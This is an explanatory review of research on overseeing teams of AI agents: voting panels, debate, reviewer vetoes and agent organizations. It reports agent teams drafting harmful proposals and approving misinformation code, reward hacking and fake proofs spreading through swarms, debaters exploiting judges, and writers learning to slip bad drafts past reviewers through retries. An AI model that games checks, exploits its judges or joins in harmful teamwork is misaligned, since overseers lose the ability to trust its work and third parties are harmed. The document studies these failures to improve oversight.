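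Panels can also show people which decisions to review. In Patel and colleagues' system, about 11% of votes were close enough to call in more agents, and in one case a 3–2 split over how serious a security fault was led to a human review. For twenty agents that together take 600 actions an hour, 11% would be 66 close votes, about twice what one person can review. That is much more manageable than reviewing all 600, but it would miss errors that all the models share. The reviewer should spend some time on a random sample of the unanimous approvals.

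## Debate between language models

The models on a voting panel never see one another's answers, so when one model detects a trap in a question, the others don't benefit. Researchers have tried to fix this by letting models argue. They use the word "debate" for two procedures. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over several rounds and then vote. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 to make answers more accurate. In debate before a judge, two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge, either a person or another model, decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this procedure in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their own.

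Results from debate before a judge are more directly relevant to oversight than results from multi-agent debate, because debate before a judge is only useful if it helps the judge decide well. Multi-agent debate is meant to produce an answer, and nobody has to read the discussion.

### Discussion against a plain vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit of multi-agent debate comes from the discussion and how much from voting among several answers. They ran five copies of one model on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, everyday situations, common sense, and choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Debates lasted two, three or five rounds. In some, every agent saw all the others' answers, in some it saw only a few, and in others a central agent combined the answers. The researchers compared these debates with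 a plain vote on the five answers the agents gave before any discussion.

| Model | One agent | Best debate | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The figures are average accuracies over the seven benchmarks. The debate column shows the best of nine debate versions for each model. This selection favors debate, but voting was still more accurate.

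For Qwen, though, the vote's lead comes entirely from the two maths benchmarks. On arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time, while the best overall version of debate was right 76% of the time. On the other five benchmarks, that version of debate beat the vote by about one point on average. With Llama, the vote beat the best overall version of debate on six of the seven benchmarks.

Longer discussions were mostly less accurate. When every Qwen agent saw all the answers, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. On arithmetic it fell to 67%, well below the 81% that one agent achieved alone.

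Both models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Choi and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size) on two of the benchmarks, where the vote and the best debate scored within half a point of each other.

### An urn without arguments

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a round of discussion does not change an agent's expected chance of being right. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

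An agent's belief can be pictured as an urn that holds six green balls for the right answer and four red balls for a wrong one. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back, so it is right 60% of the time. Five agents with identical urns each give an answer. Every agent then adds a ball of the matching colour to its urn for each of the five answers.

If four of the five answers were right, each urn now holds ten green balls out of fifteen, and each agent's chance of being right rises to 67%. If only one was right, each urn holds seven green balls and the chance falls to 47%. On average, three of the five answers are right, which gives nine green balls, so the average chance stays at 60%.

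Voting helps in this example. A majority of five independent draws is right about 68.3% of the time. If the agents discuss for one round before voting, this falls to about 67.5%. The answers after discussion all depend on the same five earlier ones, so the agents are more likely to be wrong together, which is again the problem of correlated errors.

The theorem requires that the agents start with the same beliefs and see all the answers, or at least that they agree on average with the agents whose answers they see. It can fail if the agents are arranged in a ring and see only their neighbours' answers, although accuracy stayed roughly flat in the ring experiment too. The most important assumption is that agents only count answers. People hope that debate will work because sound arguments persuade better than unsound ones, but the urn model leaves out arguments. The theorem therefore describes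 what happens when arguments make no difference, and can't show that they are useless. The small models in the experiments may well have behaved as the theorem describes, since the average agent's accuracy hardly changed from round to round.

Choi and colleagues also tested how accurate debate could be if right answers did have an advantage. They used the answer key to lock in an agent's answer as soon as it was right, and Qwen's average accuracy rose to about 83%. A practical version, in which an agent kept any answer that matched the majority, reached about 76%, roughly the same as the plain vote.

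### Agreement for the wrong reasons

If agents mostly count answers, discussion should increase agreement more than accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found this pattern in teams of ten copies of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared debate with self-correction, in which each agent revised its answer without seeing the others' answers. On hard exam questions, 90% of the Qwen agents in a typical debate ended up agreeing, compared with 82% under self-correction, but the team's accuracy was lower (61% compared with 67%). Debate scored below self-correction in all six combinations of model and benchmark, though for Llama the gaps could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as much text, because every agent had to read what the others wrote.

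A third condition gave agents other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen answered 63% of hard maths problems correctly with this irrelevant reasoning and 59% with reasoning about the problem itself. The irrelevant reasoning may have contained some useful arithmetic, but one would still expect relevant reasoning to help more.

The worst result came from Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the same maths problems. After reading the others' reasoning, agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time. The team was right on 21% of problems, although at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 53%. The agents saw only shortened versions of one another's reasoning, which may have made it harder to tell good reasoning from bad.

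Agents in a debate sometimes change their answers without being persuaded by the others. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 questions to five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which disagreed on 1,048 of them. On those questions, agents changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing any other agent's answer. Counting every change during a debate as influence would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the agents influenced one another.

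Colleagues' answers did influence some agents. Among agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 29% switched to a colleague's answer after seeing only the others' answers, without their reasons. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In a separate test that varied how many of an agent's four colleagues were right, the agent mostly followed the majority. It was right 14% of the time when one colleague was right and 89% of the time when three were.

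Seeing the others' full reasoning made individual agents more accurate on the divided questions (46%, compared with 42% after self-reflection), but the group's vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both conditions. Exchanging reasoning used 57% more text than self-reflection.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, blame sycophancy, by which they mean agreeing with other agents at the expense of the task. They gave larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, instructions for eight levels of agreeableness, from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Teams of peacemakers generally did worst, and the best teams often mixed the two. But the instructions made only a small difference. Two Qwen agents answering common-sense questions scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, depending on their assigned levels, while a single Qwen model scored 85.5%.

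The main evidence is a correlation of 0.90 between how often an agent abandoned a right answer and how sycophantic another model rated it. The correlation is partly built in, because the rating was based on answers that changed without independent reasoning, and an agent that never changes its answer will score low on both measures. The "disagreement collapse" rates, which reach 86%, count every debate that began with at least one right answer and didn't end with the agents agreeing on a right answer. They therefore include debates in which the agents were still divided at the end. A stalemate is much better for oversight than false agreement, because a person can see that something is unresolved.

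### Corrections and collapses

Despite the evidence so far, banning discussion could be a mistake, because debate can correct more wrong majorities than it creates. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) compared the majority answers before and after 6,925 debates, each between three copies of the same model. In 253 debates, a right majority became wrong, which they call a collapse. Nearly all the debates used small models that the researchers ran themselves. For those models, always keeping the first majority would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, in which a wrong majority became right, and accuracy would have been 8.5 percentage points lower.

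This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, who found that the plain vote did better. Ties may be part of the explanation. Three agents facing a question with up to ten options can easily give three different answers. In the study that favored debate, the researchers then took the first one alphabetically, which made the vote easy to beat. A later comparison with agents that revised their answers privately also suggests that much of debate's advantage came from settling ties. Debate did 1.4 to 4.8 points better when a tie counted as a wrong answer. When ties earned the credit that a random choice between the tied answers would get, the difference ranged from 0.4 points worse to 1.6 points better.

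Collapse also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama changed their answers about equally often during debates, but Sonnet lost 2% of its correct majorities, while Llama lost 8%. Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to medium reduced collapses from 43 to 33 and corrections from 78 to 49 across 2,000 questions. Debate may have less opportunity to help or harm when the models are stronger.

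In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (January 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues responded to the martingale result by changing the conditions under which it holds. They first made the starting answers more varied by sampling ten and keeping five that were as different from each other as possible. For Qwen, this raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91%.

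They also trained the agents to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and to use the confidence other agents stated. The training rewarded high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. In terms of the urn, a confident answer adds more balls. If right answers added two balls each and wrong ones added one, a round of discussion would raise an agent's average chance of being right from 60% to about 66%. This works only if agents are more confident when they are right. Without such training, they often aren't, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found extreme overconfidence in all their teams.

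With both changes, debate beat the plain vote by about two points on average across six benchmarks. The tests used the same two small models as Choi and colleagues. The comparison slightly favors debate, because the vote used five answers and the diverse start needed ten. But debate also improved on two benchmarks that were not included in the training, which suggests that the gains generalize. Calibrated confidence would also help a human overseer, who could check the agents' low-confidence answers first.

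### Debate before a judge

Irving and colleagues argued that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debater who defends a false answer has to support it with other false claims, and the opponent needs to point out only one of them for the judge to check.

It has been unclear whether real judges can do this. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarize the earlier experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone. The hidden text seems a fair model of a company with AI agents, where an agent may have read four hundred files and its manager none, though some researchers consider it artificial.

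In the experiment that Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, people judged claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three short turns each. The researchers collected 507 human judgments in five conditions and arranged for about half the people in each condition to start with a false general belief about the topic.

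In the main condition, debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, people questioned a single AI adviser that defended an assigned answer, right or wrong. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Judging by the percentages, the main debate condition had only about 90 people and the single-adviser condition about 80. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve. After the procedure, the two groups were nine points apart, but a gap that size could be due to chance in groups this small. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than guessing. A manager who was wrong 42% of the time about whether to release a change to the payment system would still be a poor safeguard.

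People's confidence after the debate gave some indication of which judgments to trust. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the case in groups, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 74% of those made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Combining several people's judgments also helped. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the case after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

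Debate helped model judges less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate could teach them little, and a good case for the wrong answer could mislead them. The gap in ability between these judges and the debaters was also fairly small.

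The conformity found in multi-agent debate also appeared among the judges. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer gave it up only 18% of the time. Panels of seven judges, drawn at random from five models and given different personas, showed the opposite pattern, at 11% and 28%. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. A company that wants a model to judge debates would do better to count separate verdicts than to require a consensus.

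The researchers wrote these simple factual claims themselves, and no outside experts verified them. The researchers also assigned each debater a side, as with the human devil's advocates whose staged dissent did little to open people's minds. The staged disagreement between models did seem to help, perhaps because there was a right answer and the judge could compare the arguments for both sides.

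### Advisers who may change sides

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops the assigned sides of ordinary debate. Two advisers that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and after each turn either one may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker model, the judge, then makes the final decision. On expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time with this procedure and 49.2% with ordinary debate. The test focused on questions where the advisers disagreed and at least one was right, so ordinary debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random.

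The gain has a simple explanation. Suppose that the advisers end up agreeing on the right answer with probability *T*, still disagree with probability *D*, and otherwise agree on a wrong answer. If the judge accepts whatever they agree on, and picks the right side of a remaining disagreement with probability *q*, the judge's accuracy is

*T* + *D* × *q*

In ordinary debate the advisers can't concede, so *T* is 0%, *D* is 100% and accuracy equals *q*. With cooperation, *T* might be 50%, *D* 30% and the chance of wrong agreement 20%. A judge with a *q* of 55% would then be right 66.5% of the time instead of 55%, without getting better at judging.

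In that example the judge contributes nothing in 70% of cases. Accuracy goes up because the judge defers to more capable advisers, which is hard to call better oversight. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest, and argue that ordinary debate is just as vulnerable if they aren't. This seems to overlook that in an ordinary debate, each adviser has a reason to expose the other's lies. Two cooperating advisers that share a false belief or a hidden aim can agree at once and leave the judge nothing to examine. The cooperative procedure looks better suited to honest mistakes, and ordinary debate to agents that nobody has reason to trust.

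### Debate as a source of rewards

Developers can also use the judge's verdict to train the debaters by rewarding the winner. This could reduce reward hacking, in which a model may learn to raise its score without doing what its developers wanted. For example, an agent might write code that passes the tests and does nothing else. If an opponent can earn a reward by pointing this out, the agent should get less reward for writing such code.

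The evidence from 2026 is encouraging but mixed. Carro and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker model as judge made answers to maths problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

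*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton and colleagues, reports the result most relevant to oversight. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's judgments supply the rewards. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking compared with standard RLAIF. The result directly addresses whether an agent will try to fool its reviewers, while higher accuracy on exam questions is little evidence of that. But Wells and colleagues' debaters learned to exploit their judge in much the same setting. Developers who train this way should therefore keep some separate tests that never feed into the rewards.

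### Disagreement as an alarm

Even if discussion improves nothing, the agents' disagreements might still show a person which decisions to check, as close votes on a panel do.

Hao and colleagues' data suggest that disagreement between copies of a model can be a useful warning of error. On questions where the five copies of GPT-4o initially disagreed, individual answers were right only 37% of the time, compared with 75% for a single copy over all questions. An alarm at every disagreement would have flagged 21% of the questions. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that these included about half of the questions the vote got wrong. On the other half, all five copies gave the same wrong answer, so no alarm would have sounded. A panel of different models might catch more of those errors.

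In 1,365 debates that began with a correct majority, Li and colleagues found that initial disagreement was also a good predictor of collapse. When a debate that collapsed was compared with one that didn't, the collapsed debate had more initial disagreement about 88% of the time. But disagreement often came before corrections too. It shows that a question is in doubt without showing which side is right, so an automatic rule such as keeping the first majority is a poor response. A better response is to add a check that the agents don't share, such as a person or a test that runs the code.

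Any warning of a false consensus has to come before the agents' discussion, because more than half of the collapses that Li and colleagues recorded began in the first round. By the end, a false consensus can look very solid. Bertalanič and Fortuna's Qwen teams showed 90% agreement in their final answers but were wrong on nearly two questions in five, which a manager who saw only those answers might not have guessed. Saving each agent's first answer takes almost no extra resources.

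Agents must be free to agree to provide this alarm, because debaters with assigned sides disagree about every change, including the safe ones. If two agents answer separately, disagree, and still disagree after looking for the crux, a person gets a warning and a specific point to check. This would use the cooperative procedure but leave the decision with the person in the cases that matter most. The person should still check some of the cases in which one agent gave way, since it may have done so too easily.

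If reviewing models disagreed on 21% of the 600 actions an hour in the earlier example, they would raise 126 alarms an hour, about four times as many as one person can review. Exam questions are harder than most of what agents do, so the actual rate of disagreement may be much lower, but a company would have to measure it on its own work.

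## Teams of AI agents with built-in reviewers

Unlike models in a debate, agents in an organization act on their answers, for example by running code on a company's data or writing a proposal for a client, so a bad answer can do harm before anyone reads it. One way to prevent this is to give a reviewer agent a veto. Two systems from early 2026 rely on such vetoes, and their developers report that the reviewers catch many errors. Other 2026 research found teams in which agents ignored one another's objections or copied one another's cheating.

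### The team of rivals

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of more than fifty specialized agents that together analyse companies' financial data. All five researchers work for Isotopes AI, which sells the system, so they have a commercial reason to report good results.

The agents share a goal but have opposing jobs. A planner breaks the user's request into steps and sets criteria for the results. The user has to approve this plan before work starts. Other agents then write code, a separate program runs it on the data, and critics check the output against the criteria. An agent can't declare its own work finished, even if it passes every automatic test. When a critic rejects something, the same team tries again with the same plan. If the rejections continue, or if two critics make contradictory demands,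 the system refers the problem to a person.

Each critic can veto work for one kind of fault. Separate critics check plans, code and charts, and another compares the final output with what the user wanted. Because they check different things, the arrangement is closer to a division of labour than to redundancy. The critics run on models from different providers than the agents they judge. That may help less than Isotopes hopes, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

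In one task, the agents had to match nine PDF invoices from three suppliers with the expenses in a company's accounts. The planner divided the task into eight steps, including one for each supplier to extract the details from its invoices. The code critic rejected the first attempt at each of these three steps because the extracted data lacked invoice numbers for the health-care supplier, dates for the telecommunications supplier, and totals for the cloud provider. The health-care step took four attempts and the other two took two each. The remaining five steps, which included standardizing the suppliers' names and matching invoices to payments, passed on the first attempt.

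None of these faults would have crashed the program, which would have produced a table with the right columns and some empty cells. The matching step would still have run and given plausible results. After the corrections, the system matched eight invoices and marked the ninth, for $425, as awaiting payment. The session took 12.8 minutes, and about 40% of that time went to retries.

The task suits a reviewer agent because someone can state in advance that every invoice needs a number, a date and a total. Ordinary software would work just as well, since a single line of code that rejects empty cells would have caught all three faults with less computation than a language model.

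### Counting what the critics caught

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report on 522 sessions with the system in commercial use. The work passed at the first attempt in 130 sessions, and the critics intervened in the other 392. The code critic resolved 337 of these, the chart critic 7, and the critic that checks the final output another 7. Users rejected the result in the remaining 41.

The paper's claim to intercept over 90% of errors is based on its 92.1% success rate, which includes the 130 sessions that never needed a correction. Of the 392 sessions that did, 351 (89.5%) ended with a result the user accepted.

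Even the 89.5% figure may not be the share of errors that the critics caught. If a critic wrongly rejected good work and then approved a second version, the session counted as a success for the critic. The researchers couldn't measure how often this happened, but they argue that it does little harm because critics tend to approve later attempts. The figure also relies on users to notice what the critics missed. A user who accepted a report with a wrong total would count as satisfied.

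One of the paper's arguments is circular. It multiplies the share of sessions that needed a critic by the share that each layer of critics missed, and finds that the result matches the share of sessions that users rejected. But the calculation is

(392 / 522) × (48 / 392) × (41 / 48) = 41 / 522

and everything except the 41 and the 522 cancels out. The two figures would match however strongly the critics' errors were correlated, so the match is no evidence that the layers fail independently.

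The critic of the final output resolved only 7 of the 48 sessions that still had a problem when they reached it. According to the paper, the remaining faults were mostly misunderstandings of what the user meant, matters of taste, and unusual cases that required knowledge the agents didn't have. A critic that compares code with a written criterion can't tell when the criterion itself is wrong.

The reported overhead of 38.6% is the share of the 392 sessions' total cost that went on second and later attempts. These retries added about 63% to the cost of the first attempts. Neither figure includes the cost of the critics during the first attempt, so the full cost of the checking is higher. Retries took up 22% of the working time. 109 of the 392 sessions needed six or more extra attempts, and they accounted for 68% of the spending on retries.

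For comparison, the researchers gave a reconciliation task to a single leading model ten times. It found the true discrepancy of $40 six times and was equally confident when it was wrong. When they asked it to check its work in five trials where it had been right, it switched to a wrong answer in three. The team of rivals was right in 18 of 20 trials, but it took 4.2 minutes, compared with one or two for the single model. With so few trials, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and the single model could have made a second or third attempt in the time the team took. The paper also calls this the same invoice task, but its account of the full run mentions an unpaid invoice for $425 and no discrepancy of $40.

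In a better-controlled experiment, which the paper summarizes, Huang and colleagues put faulty agents into teams with different structures. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchical team and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two others. Letting agents challenge one another's output or adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors. This suggests that reviewer agents can catch ordinary mistakes.

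### A fact checker with the sources and a critic without them

*Artificial Organisations*, by William Waites of the University of Southampton, describes a system that writes documents from source material. One agent drafts the text. A fact checker, which can open the sources, rejects the draft as "fabricated" if even one claim lacks support. A draft that passes goes to a critic, which sees the assignment and the text but not the sources, and scores the text from 0 to 100. If the score is below 85, the draft goes back to the writer with comments from both reviewers.

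Waites sensibly hides the sources from the critic, because someone who knows that the evidence exists may not notice that the text never presents it. Scientific journals also try to withhold some information from reviewers, but they depend on people following the rules. Waites's critic has no function that opens the source files, so no instruction or persuasive message can get it to look at them.

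The system worked on 474 projects and completed 327. The fact checker judged 733 documents and rejected 381 (52%). Waites argues that the nearly even split shows genuine quality control, because a careless checker would approve nearly everything and an unreasonable one would reject nearly everything. But a checker that decided by coin toss would also reject about half. To find out whether the verdicts were right, someone would have to check a sample of them against the sources.

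The fact checker can also label a true statement "fabricated." When the system wrote about its own features, the checker rejected six projects in a row. Some of the drafts described real features that the sources didn't document. A strict checker should probably reject undocumented claims, but as a result, 52% is not the rate at which the writer made things up.

In 98 projects with complete scores, the final draft scored an average of 25 points more than the first. Some of this increase is expected because a project continues until the critic's score is high enough. The writer may have produced better documents or learned what this critic rewards.

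Waites acknowledges that there was no control group, so nobody knows whether one agent with the same sources and the same number of attempts would have done as well. All the agents used models from the Claude 4.5 family, and a person supervised them throughout. The system drafted the paper about itself under Waites's direction.

The most interesting result comes from a single case, in which the writer had to produce a literature review from a search transcript containing only titles, authors' names and snippets of text. The first draft invented themes, and the fact checker rejected it. The second only asked for clarification and also failed. The third was a plain bibliography, which passed the fact check but got 28 points from the critic because it wasn't a review. In the fourth, the writer refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives. The critic gave this draft 85, exactly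 the pass mark, and then gave a more developed refusal 92.

Nobody had told the writer to refuse. Invented material failed the fact check, thin material failed the critic, and an honest explanation passed both. This suggests that two reviewers with different information can reward honesty even when neither has it as a goal. However, the agents had access to texts about how institutions produce honest behaviour, which may have given the writer the idea. Waites mentions an earlier, similar case in which the agents had no such texts.

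### Retries weaken a veto

In both systems, a writer whose work is turned down can try again. Suppose that a reviewer misses a share *m* of bad drafts, and that each new draft gives it a fresh chance to make a mistake. A writer that submits *k* bad drafts gets at least one of them approved with probability

1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

If *m* is 20%, a writer that never fixes the problem still gets a bad draft through within six attempts 74% of the time.

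Real reviewers should do better than this in most cases, since a reviewer that spotted a fault once will probably spot it again, and writers usually correct the faults a reviewer reports. But feedback also shows the writer what the reviewer looks for, and a writer that prioritizes approval over correctness could use that to hide the fault. Isotopes limits this danger by involving a person after repeated rejections. A company could also have a person check any work that passed only after many attempts. In Isotopes's data, more than a quarter of the sessions that needed correcting took six or more extra attempts, but the paper doesn't report whether users rejected the results of those sessions more often.

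### Teams that behave worse than a single agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with organizations built from the same model on 12 tasks in which harmful choices could bring better business results. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to know whether agents that each follow ethical guidelines still do so as a team.

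Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy. Each was a client's request based on a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, for example over discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern, and emailed one another. A communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine the discussion before writing its own proposal.

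A software team handled the other two tasks. A project manager divided the work into tickets for coding agents, and each coder asked another to approve its code. One task was to recommend news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without spending too much or missing real cases.

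With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy, seven language models scored ethics by how closely a proposal followed the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The difference was largest for requests that invited harm. In one case, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans and mentioned that low-income households and some minority communities were its most profitable customers. Shen and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's alignment blog reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organization scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target these customers and suggested programmes to improve their finances. The organization proposed finding them by postcode and offering them automatic refinancing.

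Across the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than organizations did, on the original scale from 1 to 7. Refusals get nearly full marks for ethics, but they explain only about a fifth of this gap, which was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left them out. The researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, these raters gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organizations 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not experts in ethics, but the difference is large enough that biases in the language models' ratings are unlikely to explain it.

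### How constraints and objections got lost

When agents divide the work, a constraint can be lost without any of them deciding to drop it. In one run of the news task, the team's documentation included a commitment to minimize misinformation, but another agent wrote a ranking formula that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. As a result, 88% of the team's recommendations were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. The team's articles also got more views than the single agent's (4.1 million compared with 2.7 million), because the researchers had given false stories higher expected view counts.

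An organization can score badly on ethics because of an ordinary misunderstanding rather than greed. The team's formula ranked articles by how likely they were to be false and how confident the model was, which would suit a list of articles to remove. Perhaps one agent wrote it for that purpose and another used it for recommendations.

The team had a review step that should have caught such errors. In another example from the same task, a coder that had received no instructions about misinformation devised a method that maximized it. The coder asked the agent responsible for the ranking to approve the method. That agent had written a more balanced method of its own, but it approved the harmful one without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers in these teams tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed.

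The consultancy lost objections in a different way. Agents with a broad view of the client's request sometimes raised ethical concerns, while those working on financial projections or web searches got on with their tasks. Agents that hadn't considered the ethics often ignored emails from those that had. If an agent refused to take part, the others stopped writing to it and continued without it. The communications director therefore heard mainly from agents willing to help.

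Some objections made the proposals harder to challenge. Agents often kept a colleague's harmful idea and added caveats instead of rejecting it. The loan proposal gained a plan for documenting the bank's reasons in case regulators asked. Agents trained to be helpful seem to help one another too, and an objector that can only advise may help a harmful plan survive scrutiny.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research, attributes the results to diffusion of responsibility, which would make them related to social loafing in people. This explanation fits the approvers that ran a few tests and moved on, but it fits less well where an agent had only part of the task, since that agent may never have had the information that would have made it responsible.

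Changing the organization's structure made little difference. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical, some flat, and some with all communication running through a central agent. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more. The versions varied who worked on the proposal and who could email whom, but none included a reviewer with the power to block it.

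The researchers also report that "naive review-based interventions" did not close the gap. This result matters to anyone who plans to fix an agent organization by adding a reviewer, but the paper covers it in one line, without a design or any figures. It isn't clear whether the reviewers had a veto, what they knew about the original request, or whether they narrowed the gap at all.

### A newer model and a smaller gap

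With Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the successor to Opus 4.1 (August 2025), most of the gap disappeared in two of the three settings. In the consultancy, working as an organization lowered the ethics score by 0.48 with Opus 4.1 but by only 0.05 with Opus 4.5. In the sepsis task, the difference fell from 0.15 to less than 0.01. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, but the gap between working alone and in a team stayed about the same.

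Shen and colleagues suspect that extra safety training explains the difference, since Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 specifically for safety as an agent, including on email tasks. The consultancy communicates by email, so the training may have carried over to it more easily than to the news task. Even with Opus 4.5, the organizations occasionally produced a very unethical proposal, notably for a car plant and an election campaign.

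The consultancy's business advantage shrank too, from 0.55 to 0.06. Much of the Opus 4.1 organizations' advantage over single agents therefore seems to have come from doing things a single agent would have declined to do. If so, a company that uses a better-behaved model on such tasks may have little reason to pay for a team.

Two other models showed no such gap, but this isn't reassuring. Single agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics, so there was little room for teamwork to lower their scores. GPT-5-mini teams often failed to send their emails or format them correctly, and they did worse at business than single agents. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1.

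The sepsis results also depend on what counts as ethical. Single agents often chose to treat every patient, which misses no one but costs far too much. The organizations tried more approaches and found cheaper policies that missed some cases. A hospital with a fixed budget might prefer one of those policies, even though it would get a lower ethics score.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

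A veto stops rejected work from going further, but experiments on cheating suggest that the work can still influence other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that seldom cheated when they worked alone did so 94% of the time once they had seen a teammate get away with it, and they kept cheating in new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those next to a cheating agent also cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

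tbreak reports that in a Google DeepMind case study, Davide Paglieri and five co-authors gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents with a shared library of results. After one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, fake solutions spread to all the remaining open problems within 27 minutes.

Other agents in the same group noticed the fakes and, without prompting from people, audited them, warned their colleagues, stopped working on the task and filed complaints. But skybrian wrote in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, a forum post about the study, that nobody was monitoring the complaint box. The agents that objected were right but, like the objectors in the consultancy, had no power to stop anything.

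One precaution is to limit what agents see of one another's work, which the team of rivals does to some extent. When a step takes three attempts, the coordinating agents receive only the approved version, although the system saves some lessons from failed attempts for later use. Limiting what agents see is in tension with the lesson from aircraft carriers, where everyone learns from near misses. A company can probably do both by sending the full record of a cheat to the people who can repair the check and telling the other agents, at most, that the loophole is closed.

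### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Isotopes counted a session as a success if the user accepted the result. By that standard the loan proposal might have been a success, since it gave the bank what it had asked for. Shen and colleagues did not check for missing invoice numbers. The same team could easily make fewer mistakes than a single agent and still do more harm.

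The reviewers' power explains some of the remaining differences. An agent in the consultancy could object only by email, and the communications director could finish the proposal without its agreement. The reviewers at Isotopes and in Waites's system can block work until it is changed. But a veto is not enough on its own, because the coders in the software team could reject one another's work and usually didn't. They were also writing their own code, whereas the critics at Isotopes only review.

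A reviewer's criteria probably matter as much as its power. A critic that looks for a missing invoice number knows exactly what to check. The client's letter to the consultancy contained no rule against targeting poor neighbourhoods, so the agents had to rely on their general sense of what is harmful. A written criterion helps only if it reaches the reviewer as part of the review. The news task had a written limit of 5% misinformation, but the agent that needed it received a ticket without it, and the approver ran tests that didn't cover it.

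Waites credits the separation between the two reviewers for much of what the system achieves, while Shen and colleagues blame separation for the lost constraints. These accounts seem to disagree, but the agents lacked different kinds of information. Waites hides evidence from the critic but lets it read the whole assignment and the whole draft, whereas the coders in the software team lacked parts of the assignment. It seems sensible to restrict evidence when that keeps two judgements independent, and to give every reviewer the full list of constraints.

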